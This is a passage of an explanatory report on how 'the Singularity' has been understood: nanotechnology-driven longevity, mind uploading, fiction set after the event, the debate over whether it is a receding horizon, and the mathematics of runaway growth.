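An Alcor text on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, says that cell repair would allow "virtually unlimited, healthy lifespans". "Unlimited" in this literature does not mean endless, and Drexler himself made an exception for severe accidents. If people who never aged had a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident every year, they would live a thousand years on average, and half would be dead within about 700.

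Some arguments for radically longer lives do not depend on molecular assemblers. *Strategies for Radically Increasing the Human Healthspan*, by Bess, quotes the book *Ending Aging*, by the biologist Aubrey de Grey and Michael Rae, on the idea that early treatments need only keep people alive until better ones arrive. For example, a woman of seventy might expect to live fifteen more years. If medicine learns in that time to give her another twenty, she will have more years ahead of her at eighty-five than she had at seventy, which leaves longer for the next treatments to be developed. Broderick came to argue similarly. In an article for the magazine *Cosmos*, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *A Future of Longevity* (2006), he relied on biology and "remarkable new medical interventions", and thought it possible, even probable, that by mid-century "everyone who chooses has the option of rejuvenation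 and indefinitely extended youth". If he was right, people could have long life, the part of this future they want most, without molecular machines or any mind greater than human.

### Moving out of the body

This vision also includes cheap molecular computers, which could run uploaded minds. According to the Extropianism FAQ, nanotechnology would provide both vastly better computers and tools fine enough to record a living brain without destroying it. An engineer would record how the neurons connect and behave, then run a model of them. The Extropians preferred "uploading" to the older term "downloading" because they expected to move into hardware with more capacity.

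Drexler thought the same procedure could lead to artificial intelligence. He argued that engineers could copy the pattern of a brain into faster parts without knowing how the pattern produces ideas, just as a photocopier reproduces a page without reading it. He estimated the gain in speed from two comparisons. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches of the 1980s were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Using the smaller factor, he imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. It would use fifteen megawatts of power and discharge three tons of boiling water every minute.

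The FAQ expects uploaded people to think only hundreds or thousands of times faster, and it is more concerned with whether an upload would be the same person as the original. If a machine scans Alice's brain and starts a copy, the original Alice still exists and will still die. The FAQ therefore describes replacing her neurons one at a time with tiny computers that behave identically, so that no second Alice appears and her consciousness is never interrupted. This avoids the duplicate but does not quite settle the question of identity, because somebody could save the discarded neurons and put them back together.

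Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did the most to popularize this picture, argues that a person is a changing pattern rather than a particular set of molecules. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a computer could match a typical human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations a second and 10¹³ bits of memory, but that uploading a specific person might take 10¹⁹ calculations a second and 10¹⁸ bits, a hundred thousand times more memory. He expected most people to be uploaded gradually, as implants took over more and more of their thinking.

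Kurzweil's account of life after the Singularity, which he expects in 2045, focuses the most on everyday matters. He predicts that tiny robots in the blood will fight infections, replace organs, add to the brain, and let people eat what they like and stay thin. He expects people to eventually change their bodies at will. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2045 date and predicts that the robots will connect people's brains to external computers. Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to go on representing human civilisation, so he does not foresee people being left behind by something alien to them, whereas Vinge thought the human era would end.

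### A goal one can plan for

This usage is most valuable for describing what would happen to individual people. A person of fifty who hears that doctors may be able to reverse ageing in forty years has a reason to stop smoking, whereas nobody can do much about a limit on what writers can describe. Drexler compared his position with rocketry. The principles of rockets were clear in the 1930s, engineers had many of the details by the early 1950s, and people could then plan to fly to the Moon. He thought the principles of molecular machinery were just as clear in 1986, so health and long life had also become "a goal one can plan for."

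Some Extropians planned seriously for this future. The answer on cryonics in the Extropianism FAQ includes a small table by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in which people live only if they sign up and cryonics works. The table leaves out the money, which a sceptic would want to spend on something else, and the probability of revival. But a reader could add estimates of both, which the storytelling sense of the Singularity does not allow.

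Broderick gave the most attention to how individual lives would change. In his comments for the 1998 exchange, he wrote that people now spend 25 years learning how to live and lose another 25 or more to failing health. Hardly anyone takes up the violin or higher mathematics in middle age, and friends laugh at those who do. With no decline ahead, he thought, ordinary people would gradually expect more of themselves.

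The comparison with rocketry is weaker than it looks, though. People flew to the Moon once it was possible, and nothing more intelligent than the engineers influenced the decision. Drexler's plan depends on machines that think a million times faster than their makers, and Broderick, in his promise to "everyone who chooses", assumes that people will still be making the choices. Drexler saw this problem more clearly than many who borrowed from him. He wrote "if we survive" twice in two sentences, and warned that the technology that cured ageing would also produce weapons able to copy themselves.

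### Stories set afterwards

If the world after the Singularity has definite features, novelists should be able to write about it, and by the turn of the century many did. Jack Dann and Gardner Dozois's 2005 anthology *Beyond Singularity* collected fourteen stories, ten of them first published between 2001 and 2004. The oldest, Brian Aldiss's "Old Hundredth", dates from 1960, more than twenty years before Vinge named the event, so the editors were evidently using the word for a kind of setting that science fiction already had.

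Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), the title story of *The Gentle Seduction* (Stiegler, 1990), follows a woman through the Singularity. She works with trees, and a man who works with computers tells her that the Singularity is coming. The idea does not appeal to her, but she is gradually seduced by the technology, which she accepts one step at a time. The online article *Marc Stiegler* explains that most people would sooner swallow a pill that mends a bad back than one that installs a computer in the forehead, and in the story the back pill comes first. By the end, humanity has met an alien mind, and many people have been unable to withstand the change. The heroine withstands it because she is so sure of who she is, and she steadies the others.

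Stiegler's heroine keeps her human reasons for what she does. Her back hurts, a treatment exists, and she takes it, and a reader who would have done the same at every stage has no obvious point at which to refuse. She also keeps her temperament, which the story treats as the one thing that matters in the end. Stiegler can leave out how the machines work because she has never been interested in that. The alien matters to the plot because it shocks people, who then need comfort. Although her mind must have grown enormously, her distinguishing trait is calm, which an author can portray without being a genius. Campbell might have excused Stiegler, who never tries to show her having a thought that he could not have had himself.

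Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) comes closer to letting the greater mind speak. A researcher makes some of his own cells intelligent, and they spread from his body until they absorb most of North America. One infected scientist talks with them, and they answer in short, stiff, polite sentences. They talk to him much as an adult talks to a small child, so Bear never has to write what they say to each other, which the scientist could not follow.

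In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), three generations of one family live through the Singularity. Machines take the planets apart and build shells of computers around the Sun. The characters copy themselves, die and come back, and by any ordinary standard they are no longer human. But the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the Singularity notes that they watch the great changes from outside and are still people underneath. The entry also mentions other ways to write about the Singularity. Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) sets the event well before the story starts, and the protagonist of Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) is made up of five linked teenagers, who are odd by the standards of their own world and so closer to the reader's.

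Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) needs none of these devices. People keep recordings of their minds and wake up in new bodies, so nobody has to die. Work is optional, and reputation has replaced money. The narrator, murdered early in the book, returns from his last recording annoyed at the loss of a few memories. He cares mainly about who gets to run the Haunted Mansion at Disney World. The characters are vain, jealous and sometimes bored, and readers understand them at once because Doctorow includes nearly everything in the post-Singularity package except minds much greater than human.

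So these books refute the storytelling sense if it means that nobody can write a story set after the event. They are much weaker evidence against Vinge's worry that writers could no longer extrapolate honestly. The writers who include superhuman minds keep the reader at a distance from them, and the one who shows everything up close leaves them out. A novel can also be vivid and convincing and still get the later world entirely wrong.

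### Assemblers without superintelligence

Doctorow's world illustrates an objection that Nick Bostrom raised in the 1998 exchange. Bostrom wrote that if mature nanotechnology arrived without superintelligence, progress would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think there would be a Singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would pose huge problems. He thought it would probably take several years before assemblers made most things.

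An assembler can build only what its instructions describe, and somebody has to write those instructions. A machine that repairs cells, for example, needs a program that can recognise a damaged cell, and until designers finish that program, assemblers can only make other things. The bottleneck therefore moves from manufacturing to design, where people still work at the usual speed.

Drexler had in effect conceded this twelve years earlier, when he relied on machines a million times faster than scientists to get cell repair done within a year. He and Bostrom agreed that design would be the slow part, but they differed over what to emphasize.

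Bostrom also considered the opposite case, superintelligence without nanotechnology, and thought it might still bring a Singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but the world could become radically different in a very short time, especially if thinking and experience count among its important features. He doubted that either technology would exist for long without the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology would provide so much computing power that superintelligence would probably follow within a few years, either built from scratch or created by uploading outstanding people and running them at high speed.

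Someone who uses the word in the post-Singularity sense can reasonably set aside the first half of this objection. A world where nobody ages and goods cost almost nothing is transformed whether it took three days or thirty years to arrive. But then the word no longer implies anything sudden or incomprehensible. If de Grey's treatments worked one after another, with each generation of doctors improving on the last, people could enter the post-Singularity world without noticing when it began.

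### How much of it exists in late 2026

The Extropianism FAQ's answer on nanotechnology says the new machines could arrive "in as little as ten years", but gives a personal guess of 20 or 25. The answer is undated, but a neighbouring one treats 1998 as the present, so the 25-year estimate would have run out in 2023. Drexler had expected machine-aided design to start shortening the timetable around 2005, give or take ten years.

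As of December 2026 nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler. Researchers can place individual atoms on a surface, as IBM's did in 1989 when they spelled out the company's name in xenon, but the process is slow and needs carefully prepared surfaces, and the apparatus does not build copies of itself. Protein design, the first of Drexler's two steps, has gone much better. When he wrote, the best programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had given up hope of designing proteins soon. AI has since largely solved the prediction problem, and the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting the shapes of natural ones. An article that Drexler paraphrased in 1985 predicted designed proteins within ten or fifteen years, or sooner, but routine design took about thirty-five.

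The FAQ gives a reasonable explanation of why the second step has not followed. It credits Tim May, another writer in the Extropian circle, with the point that the main obstacle was finding profitable uses for the intermediate technologies to fund the next stage. Designed proteins are profitable as medicines and industrial enzymes, but that gives companies a reason to improve those products and little reason to attempt a machine that builds things out of diamond.

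Longevity medicine has produced no treatment that reverses ageing in people. Drexler reported in 1986 that drugs and diets had lengthened the lives of laboratory mice by 25 to 45 per cent, but nothing comparable has happened in humans. The oldest reliably recorded person is still Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody now living is within four years of that. American life expectancy has risen by about four years since Drexler's book, mostly because fewer people die early. The nanomedicine theorist Freitas, in *Nanotechnology and Radically Extended Life Span*, an article for a magazine whose publisher sells supplements, raised the prospect of a medical revolution by the 2020s. Broderick, who had hoped that health improvements would carry people forward "step-by-step, year after year", died in Portugal on 19 April 2025, three days before his 81st birthday,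 according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Broderick, Damien*.

Uploading is further away still, but computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022, a hundred times what Kurzweil thought necessary to match a brain and a tenth of what he allowed for uploading a person. The obstacle is that nobody can scan a person's brain in the detail uploading would need. In 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram of a whole fruit-fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Both maps required cutting dead tissue into thin slices. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres, and a wiring diagram does not by itself show how strongly each connection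 acts or how it changes as a person learns. According to Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who has spent much of his career on such maps, has argued that uploading may never be possible.

The missed dates count more against the forecasters' sense of timing than against Drexler's reasoning, which made the whole schedule depend on machines that could do an engineer's work at enormous speed. Machines that can do some of that work have only just arrived, and they run on ordinary silicon chips, not molecular computers. Superintelligence was supposed to arrive along with nanotechnology and unlimited lifespans. When Altman announced that the Singularity had begun, he was referring only to superintelligence, and people were still aging.

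## The case for calling it a horizon

Several of the dates that Drexler and the Extropians set for their future have now passed. That would not have surprised Michael Lorrey, a member of the Extropians list who maintained in 1998 that nobody would ever reach the Singularity. Lorrey and a few others agreed with Vinge that people cannot see past a certain point in the future. But they thought "Singularity" was the wrong name for it, because the point depends on who is looking and moves ahead as that person advances, as the horizon does at sea.

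### Two other uses of the word

Vinge's claim is often called the event horizon, after the boundary that hides the inside of a black hole. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) explains the whole metaphor this way and says that it does not involve infinity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) uses "Event Horizon" for the belief that there is no point in predicting what lies beyond, because a dog, a Neanderthal or a person of the nineteenth century could not have done it either. Sandberg listed among the meanings of the Singularity a "prediction horizon", a date after which events become too strange to predict or understand, and Vinge replied that this was part of what he had wanted to convey. In July 1998, a member of the mailing list had already pointed out that nobody in 1798 could predict 1898 either, and that Vinge was worried less about wrong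 guesses than about people being unable to imagine the possibilities at all.

The short blog post *The event horizon is near* recommends the term "event horizon" for Kurzweil's Singularity and adds that, to an observer falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. This describes the view fairly, because a dark disc still seems to lie ahead of the traveller after the crossing. But the horizon has not moved, and the traveller is now inside it. Taken seriously, the metaphor implies that people will one day cross the horizon, which Lorrey denied.

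Yudkowsky had used "horizon" in yet another sense in 1998. The day after Damien Sullivan told the list that companies had already brought about a Singularity of sorts, Yudkowsky tried to clear up the terminology by splitting "Singularity" into two terms, Singularity::Horizon and Singularity::Transcendence. Programmers use the double colon to pick out one member of a larger group.

To explain the Horizon, Yudkowsky divided history into five "Speed Phases", each with its own doubling time. The doubling time was eons for hunter-gatherers, millennia for farmers, centuries after the printing press, and a few decades in the industrial phase. The next phase was named after collaborative filtering, software that recommends things based on what people with similar tastes have liked, and its doubling time would be a few years or months. Yudkowsky placed 1998 in the industrial phase. He did not explain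 what doubles, so the scheme is more a way of sorting periods than a measurement.

Each step up to a new phase is a Horizon. Yudkowsky thought that an internet able to instantly find whatever a person most wanted to read would make the world as incomprehensible to people of 1998 as the world of 1998 would be to Newton, though not as baffling as it would be to Socrates. Whether a Horizon has already happened therefore depends on the observer. An ancient Greek would say it has, but to someone in a later phase, people are "still plodding along".

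Transcendence is the complete remaking of the world by superintelligences, and for someone alive now its most basic feature is speed. Even a mind no smarter than an ordinary company would produce a year's progress in just under nine hours if it ran a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also imagined ten thousand years of change compressed into hours, but that would take a speed-up of several million. At a thousand times, those changes would take ten years.

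In this scheme, the Horizon is a stage on the way to a Singularity. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) describes a science-fictional universe, which he considered very slightly plausible, where godlike minds keep cancelling one another's interventions on Earth. History there has no geniuses or nuclear wars, and technology advances slowly through "a long Slow Horizon" until a Singularity becomes inevitable. For Lorrey and those who agreed with him, the Horizon does not end in a Singularity.

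### Chislenko's Concept Horizon

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commenters in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), wrote that he no longer expected a single point after which development would speed up without limit or break off unpredictably. He preferred to call the moving horizon a "Concept Horizon" because the term refers to an observer and allows many points of entry, and because the horizon's position is always elusive.

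The reference to an observer matters because a particular person makes each prediction, by picking a few quantities and estimating their future values. Chislenko thought forecasts of population, the weather or oil prices might still be fairly accurate, but that these figures no longer showed how civilisation was developing. That depended on a tangle of ideas, technologies and social arrangements, which nobody could model well and most people had never tried to. He asked how long everyone must wait before calling such a system unpredictable, and argued that for most people this Singularity had already arrived. A world with more and smarter people and machines, he thought, would confuse them about as much as the present one, but would change faster.

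People also lose sight of the future at different dates and in different subjects, so no single point marks the limit for everyone. A doctor may have a fair idea of where surgery is going but none of where finance is. Chislenko did not take the point further, but Emmanuel Charpentier, another member of the list, did. He thought the image of the horizon was "just the right thing" and suspected that there was a whole continuity of horizons, one in every domain of knowledge or ability. The idea of a single change that ended history looked to him like a doom theory, and he remarked that the last person to announce the end of history had been Karl Marx.

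For Chislenko, the observer could be an organisation as well as a person. He expected periods when change would outpace what unaided people could analyse or take part in, but he thought large research organisations might have increasingly good models of the whole system, and so might predict it better than anyone before them. In that case, the horizon could move closer for an individual while moving farther away for an institution.

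He also thought that people keep changing what they measure, paying most attention to whatever is about to peak. In his view they had already done so with population, energy and space travel before they turned to computer memory and speed. Vinge answered only this part of the comment and did not mention the Concept Horizon. He agreed that people do this, but argued that computing power deserves special attention because it has a plausible link to superhuman intelligence that the earlier measures lacked.

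*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* describes Vinge's Singularity as the time horizon past which people can no longer say anything useful, and says it should recede over time because "the horizon moves with us". That doesn't necessarily follow. The horizon at sea keeps its distance because the sea curves the same way everywhere, and the future may not be so uniform. If change speeds up and people do not get better at following it, the limit of what they can foresee will move closer to them.

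### Lorrey's chart

Lorrey tried to supply the missing guarantee. He had first put the idea to the list in February 1998, in a discussion of whether people would survive a Singularity. He said it was "not an event, but an era that never ends", and that everyone was already in it. Change would speed up, but it would seem especially strange only to those left behind, not to the people going through it.

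Lorrey drew his evidence from his own office. One colleague had a 386 computer and a modem too slow for 99 per cent of current network technology. Others programmed in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and carried files on reels of tape to an old mainframe, whose disk drives were as big as refrigerators and held 100 megabytes. These people regarded the internet as a toy or a fad. Technology was passing them by, and Lorrey saw no harm to them except to their future earnings. He did expect outmoded people in positions of power to use force against whatever was about to replace them.

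In September, after reading Vinge's message to the list, Lorrey gave the full argument. People who extrapolate from Moore's law expect the Singularity to keep getting closer. But as people approach it, they amplify their own intelligence and can imagine more, so the limit of what they can picture moves away. He concluded that the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future."

Lorrey added a chart made of typed characters, with time from the observer's present on the horizontal axis and advancement on the vertical one. An S-shaped curve climbs from the past towards the words "the singularity", written vertically at the right. Lorrey marked levels of advancement as animal, savage, human and superhuman, and these labels move with the observer. As the observer moves up, the curve contracts and the changes ahead crowd closer together. But observers at every level call themselves human, and those higher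 up are cleverer and can see further up the curve. Lorrey thought this would make up for the crowding, so the singularity would stay as far away as before. "Superhuman" only ever means what people would currently like to become. He thought the labels might also shift downwards, with people who could see further up the curve coming to regard more primitive creatures as human, as long as the two could communicate.

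An S-curve has a steepest point, which people can reach and pass. Under the Extropian FAQ's main definition, the Singularity is the time of fastest progress, so it would be that point. Lorrey's "never" applies only to the Singularity as a wall, the limit of what an observer can make out.

He crudely compared list members with a "broom pusher" and a "tribal bushman", and was sure that some people on Earth already found the internet superhumanly incomprehensible, but he offered no evidence of what any such people thought. Broderick replied that this was no doubt why such people spoke of list members in "such awe-struck terms of worship as 'geek' and 'nerd'".

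J. Maxwell Legg doubted that the gaps between groups would only widen. He told the list what he had seen while riding with his local hunt. The leaders pull away, followed by the main bunch, then the riders who cannot jump and have to use the gates, and last the people on foot. But every so often everybody stops for a drink, and even the walkers, who have taken short cuts, catch up before the hunt spreads out again. He said that riders at the head of the main bunch did the most damage because they kept trying to leapfrog the leaders, and he admitted to having been one of them.

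### How far ahead a person can see

Lorrey gave no numbers for the balance that his argument depends on. An example invented for this report shows what that balance requires. Suppose a person can follow the consequences of four doublings in a technology's power, but no more. How far ahead this person can see is then the number of doublings understood multiplied by the time each one takes.

| | Doublings understood | Time per doubling | Distance seen ahead |
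|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, unaided person | 4 | 2 years | 8 years |
| Fast change, unaided person | 4 | 3 months | 1 year |
| Fast change, enhanced person | 32 | 3 months | 8 years |

The enhanced person can see as far ahead as anyone could before, so for her, Lorrey is right that the horizon has kept its distance. By the same date, the unaided person has lost seven years of foresight. Chislenko's reference to an observer matters because no single figure is correct for both of them.

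This balance is hard to keep, though. Four doublings multiply a quantity by 16, while 32 multiply it by more than four billion. To see eight years ahead in the fast world, the enhanced person must make sense of a vastly larger change than her ancestors did over the same period. That may be possible, but Lorrey assumed it. If enhancement let her foresee only 16 doublings, she would see four years ahead, and her horizon would be nearer than before even though she was much cleverer.

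For the unaided person, even the direction the horizon moves is uncertain. At the start she can see as far as year 8. If the doubling time takes twenty years to shrink from two years to three months, then in year 20 she can see as far as year 21, and her horizon has moved ahead on the calendar, as predicted in the FAQ. If the same change takes five years, then in year 5 she can see only as far as year 6, and she can no longer foresee developments in year 7 that she could have foreseen at the start. Her horizon has moved towards her, which happens at sea only when the observer descends.

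In the example, every change is also more of the same, so a cleverer person only has to count more doublings. A doubling that brought in a new kind of mind might not be a step that anyone could count.

### Kelly's travelling mirage

In 1998 Hanson invited Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, to comment, but Kelly did not. Eight years later Kelly made his own case in "The Singularity Is Always Near," an essay in The Technium, on his website. He argues that the Singularity is an effect of drawing exponential growth on paper, an argument that does not depend on anybody's intelligence.

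On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve runs almost flat for a long time and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If a quantity doubles every two years, its value ten years before the end of the chart is one thirty-second of the final value, about 3 per cent, whether the chart ends in 1900, 2006 or 3006. People who see the steep rise naturally conclude that something extraordinary is about to happen, but its position depends only on where the chart ends. Kelly reproduces a set of pictures by Philip Winston in which the curve rises to a vertical Singularity thirty years ahead. When Winston continues the curve for another ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes nearly flat and a new steep rise appears at the new edge.

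Kelly also discusses a chart of Kurzweil's that shows major events in the history of life and technology. It plots how long ago each event happened against how long the world had to wait for the next one, with both scales marked in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line leading down towards the present, and the line stops about thirty years short. Kevin Drum, a writer at the *Washington Monthly*, extended it, and it appeared to show the Singularity happening now. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. (Franklin had been dead for ten years, but any survivor would do.)

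Kelly seems at least partly right about this, because the gaps between events on any chart of this kind have to shrink towards the present, whenever somebody draws it. If an event happened thirty years ago and the next one has already happened, the gap between them cannot be more than thirty years. Kurzweil replied that extending the straight line was "utterly invalid" because the time axis itself is on a logarithmic scale. He had only wanted to show that change had accelerated in the past. But if he is right, nobody can read a date off the chart, and that was a large part of Kelly's complaint.

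Kelly also argues that people in the middle of a change cannot perceive a move to a new level, because perceiving it takes the abilities that the new level brings. He retells a friend's story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking. The others ask whether he is drunk. The writer and investor Esther Dyson told Kelly that people have a similar experience every morning when they wake up, since a dreamer does not know that waking is possible. On this view, life over the next hundred years will seem ordinary, and people will slowly notice that they have had new tools for some time. Yudkowsky's collaborative filtering is a small test of this view. Recommendation software now chooses much of what people read and watch, and few who remember 1998 would say that the world has become as incomprehensible to them as it would be to Newton. Yudkowsky may have had different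 software in mind, however.

Kelly concluded that the Singularity is "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". This is a stronger claim than Lorrey's, because Lorrey describes a real but retreating limit to what an observer can see, and a mirage is not a limit at all.

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same at every point, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. But he gave an example of why a smooth curve can still matter more at one time than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 computers to 20,000, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. It was doubling at the same rate as before, but now the growth changed how people lived.

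Kurzweil seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. As Kelly shows, nothing about an exponential curve marks out one date on it. But people compare the curve with things that do not grow along with it, such as the human population or the abilities of one human brain, and it overtakes each of those at a particular time. Yet the observer also matters in Kurzweil's account. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that growth will become so steep that it will seem to rupture history, at least from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". Somebody who had merged with the machines would presumably see a smooth curve.

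### Superintelligence as a dated event

Den Otter used the same distinction in answering Lorrey. If the Singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, or begins with it, then it will be a real event at a fixed point in time, "for example 30 years from now". Den Otter thought this was the more useful definition. Yudkowsky also saw the Singularity as "a real event that happens to a civilization", and thought Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it.

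A ship crossing the Atlantic shows how both sides can be right. The horizon recedes as the ship advances, but the ship still reaches the American coast. Lorrey's argument is about the horizon, and it gives no reason to think that a machine smarter than any human is like the horizon rather than the coast. If someone builds such a machine on a certain day, later observers may be less impressed by it, but they cannot change that date by becoming more intelligent themselves.

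In 1993, Vinge evidently pictured the Singularity as something people would reach, like a coast. He wrote that it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" as they came closer. He did not insist on a precise day. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, given that September, he said that a soft takeoff, or slow transition, would take years and that its exact beginning and end might be debatable. Altman and the more cautious Jackson had such a debate in 2026. But a vague date is different from a receding one, since people can disagree about the day a town became a city and still agree that it is one now.

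Den Otter also objected to Lorrey's examples. A software engineer may know much that a hunter in the Kalahari does not, he wrote, but they belong to the same species and share all the basic traits that make them human, while a superintelligence would be like a completely alien life form. This is a good objection, because all the gaps Lorrey described are gaps in knowledge or equipment, which a person can close. Lorrey's colleagues, for example, could have bought a better modem. Den Otter was also "not so sure" of Lorrey's reassurance that there would always be niches and reservations for people who fell behind.

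### Vinge's reply

Three days later, on 19 September, Vinge replied through Hanson. He conceded the main point, that a person who became greater than human would "regard the singularity more properly as a horizon". He still preferred his own term, "singularity", and gave two reasons.

Vinge objected to "horizon" partly because of the size of the change. The word reminded him of past technological horizons, which the flexible human mind had been able to accommodate. A woman born in 1890 could get used to cars, radio, television and the Moon landing with the brain she was born with. Vinge thought the coming change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human, which adaptation could not bridge. He had written in 1993 that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity for him, and that without it there would only be "a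 glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, Yudkowsky's Speed Phases and Lorrey's outdated office do not count as small Singularities, because everyone involved has the same kind of mind.

Vinge immediately qualified this by saying that augmented participants might take the change in their stride. He and Lorrey therefore agreed about people who are enhanced and keep up, and Lorrey had never claimed that the rest would understand what was happening. Hanson, who saw only a thickening fog of possibilities, disputed the goldfish comparison itself, but Lorrey's case does not depend on that objection. Vinge and Lorrey still disagreed about whether the person who sees the horizon retreat is the same person who set out towards it.

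Vinge's second reason was that a sailor's horizon can be said to move only if the sailor is still the same person, and he thought that a large or fast enough change would put this in doubt. He compared such a change with the growth of a fertilised egg into a child. One could argue that the early embryo has simply been enhanced, and the child certainly encompasses it, but nobody would say that the embryo advanced and found its horizon retreating.

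The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an embryo has no view of the future and so the word "horizon" does not fit it. A five-year-old would be a fairer case. She has plans and opinions, but she cannot conceive of most of what will fill her life at forty, and she will keep very few of her memories until then. Yet most people think she will be the same person at forty, and that her horizon will have moved as she grew. Lorrey could accept that case. To rule it out, Vinge would have to show that enhancement is more like the growth of an embryo than the growth of a child, and the comparison depends on that assumption.

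His other example is harder to answer. Engineers were designing distributed systems, in which a program runs on many machines at once and can copy processes, move them, combine their results and shut them down as the work requires. Vinge imagined scaling this up until some of the processes had the power of a human mind or more. Suppose an enhanced woman splits into five for the morning's work, and two of the five merge at lunch while another is shut down. If somebody then asks how far ahead she can see, it is unclear who "she" is. Vinge said this made it hard for him to see the change as "us" just moving along to better things.

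Chislenko had expected much the same future and was less troubled by it. He thought systems would become so fluid that the idea of a fixed identity would be obsolete, and that development might belong to chains of systems that create one another for a sequence of purposes. He called the prospect "death forward", because changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. But he considered this a subjective problem that people could solve simply by giving up the outdated idea of a static self and thinking of themselves as processes.

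If a process can be an observer, then it can have a horizon, and Chislenko's term still works despite Vinge's objection. But the term is then less useful to a particular person who wants to know whether she will ever see past the limit of her imagination. She learns that something will, and that it will have developed out of her. Vinge would have said much the same about an embryo and the child it becomes. He did credit the horizon metaphor with implying that change is ongoing.

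## The Singularity as runaway growth

Lorrey and Vinge disagreed about what people will be able to see as change speeds up. Many people use "the Singularity" to mean the acceleration itself. They expect runaway growth in computing power, machine intelligence, technology in general or the economy. But they draw the growth curve differently, and the Extropians' FAQ used the name for the moment when the curve stops getting steeper.

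### What people think will run away

Kurzweil thinks technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claims that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than a hundred. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil concluded from a chart of historical turning points that the rate of such changes doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the pace it has reached by its end, the first decade of the century brings 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second brings 40, and the tenth brings 10,240. The total is 20,460 years, close to Kurzweil's figure.

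That sum is finite. Kurzweil also expects spending on computing to grow exponentially, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising, but even this faster curve has a finite value on every date. Sandberg pointed out a weakness in Kurzweil's assumption that this spending grows at a fixed rate, independently of technological progress. If better technology also made people richer and so increased the spending, which seems likely, the same equations would reach infinity on a definite date.

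Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines, and Yudkowsky became the idea's best-known later advocate. This loop would start only when the right machine exists, so someone can distrust all of Kurzweil's charts and still believe in it. Machines could even overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People hardly notice differences between stupid machines, so they see nothing happening until the machines cross the narrow human range, and then it looks like an explosion.

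*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* describes another feedback loop, in which a technology such as agriculture feeds more people, who have more brains with which to invent the next technology. The FAQ expects progress to slow as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a time when progress is fastest. It calls that time singular because it happens only once in human history.

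The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve, where growth is proportional both to what people already have and to what is left to get. Growth is fastest when they have half. Under this definition, a Singularity can pass without anybody noticing, and in some fields it may already have. Sandberg mentions D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925.

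The FAQ's date of about 2035 fits this definition badly. The FAQ puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁷ bits a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second. In 1998, the cost of one engineer would buy about a hundred computers, with a combined capacity of 2 × 10¹² bits a second. Computers therefore had to improve 50,000-fold, which would take about sixteen doublings, or 32 years at two years each. This calculation estimates when machines would start to overtake brains and progress would jump, but it does not estimate when progress would peak.

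### The exponent

One equation covers most of these curves. If X is whatever is growing, and X′ is the amount it grows in a year, then

X′ = gXᵖ

where g sets the pace at the start and the exponent p sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. When p is 1, growth is proportional to size, like compound interest. When p is 2, something twice as big grows four times as fast. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.01, so that growth begins at 1 per cent a year in both cases.

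| Year | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 1, the solution is X = e^(0.01t), where t is the number of years, so X reaches about 2.72 in year 100. With p = 2, 1/X starts at 1 and falls by exactly 0.01 every year. It reaches zero in year 100, so X grows without limit as that year approaches.

If the exponent p is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, though possibly a distant one. With p = 1.1, that date is year 1000. At year 100 that curve stands at 2.87, only about 5 per cent above the exponential, and a historian with ordinary records could not tell the two apart. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At p = 0.5, the quantity reaches 2.25 in year 100.

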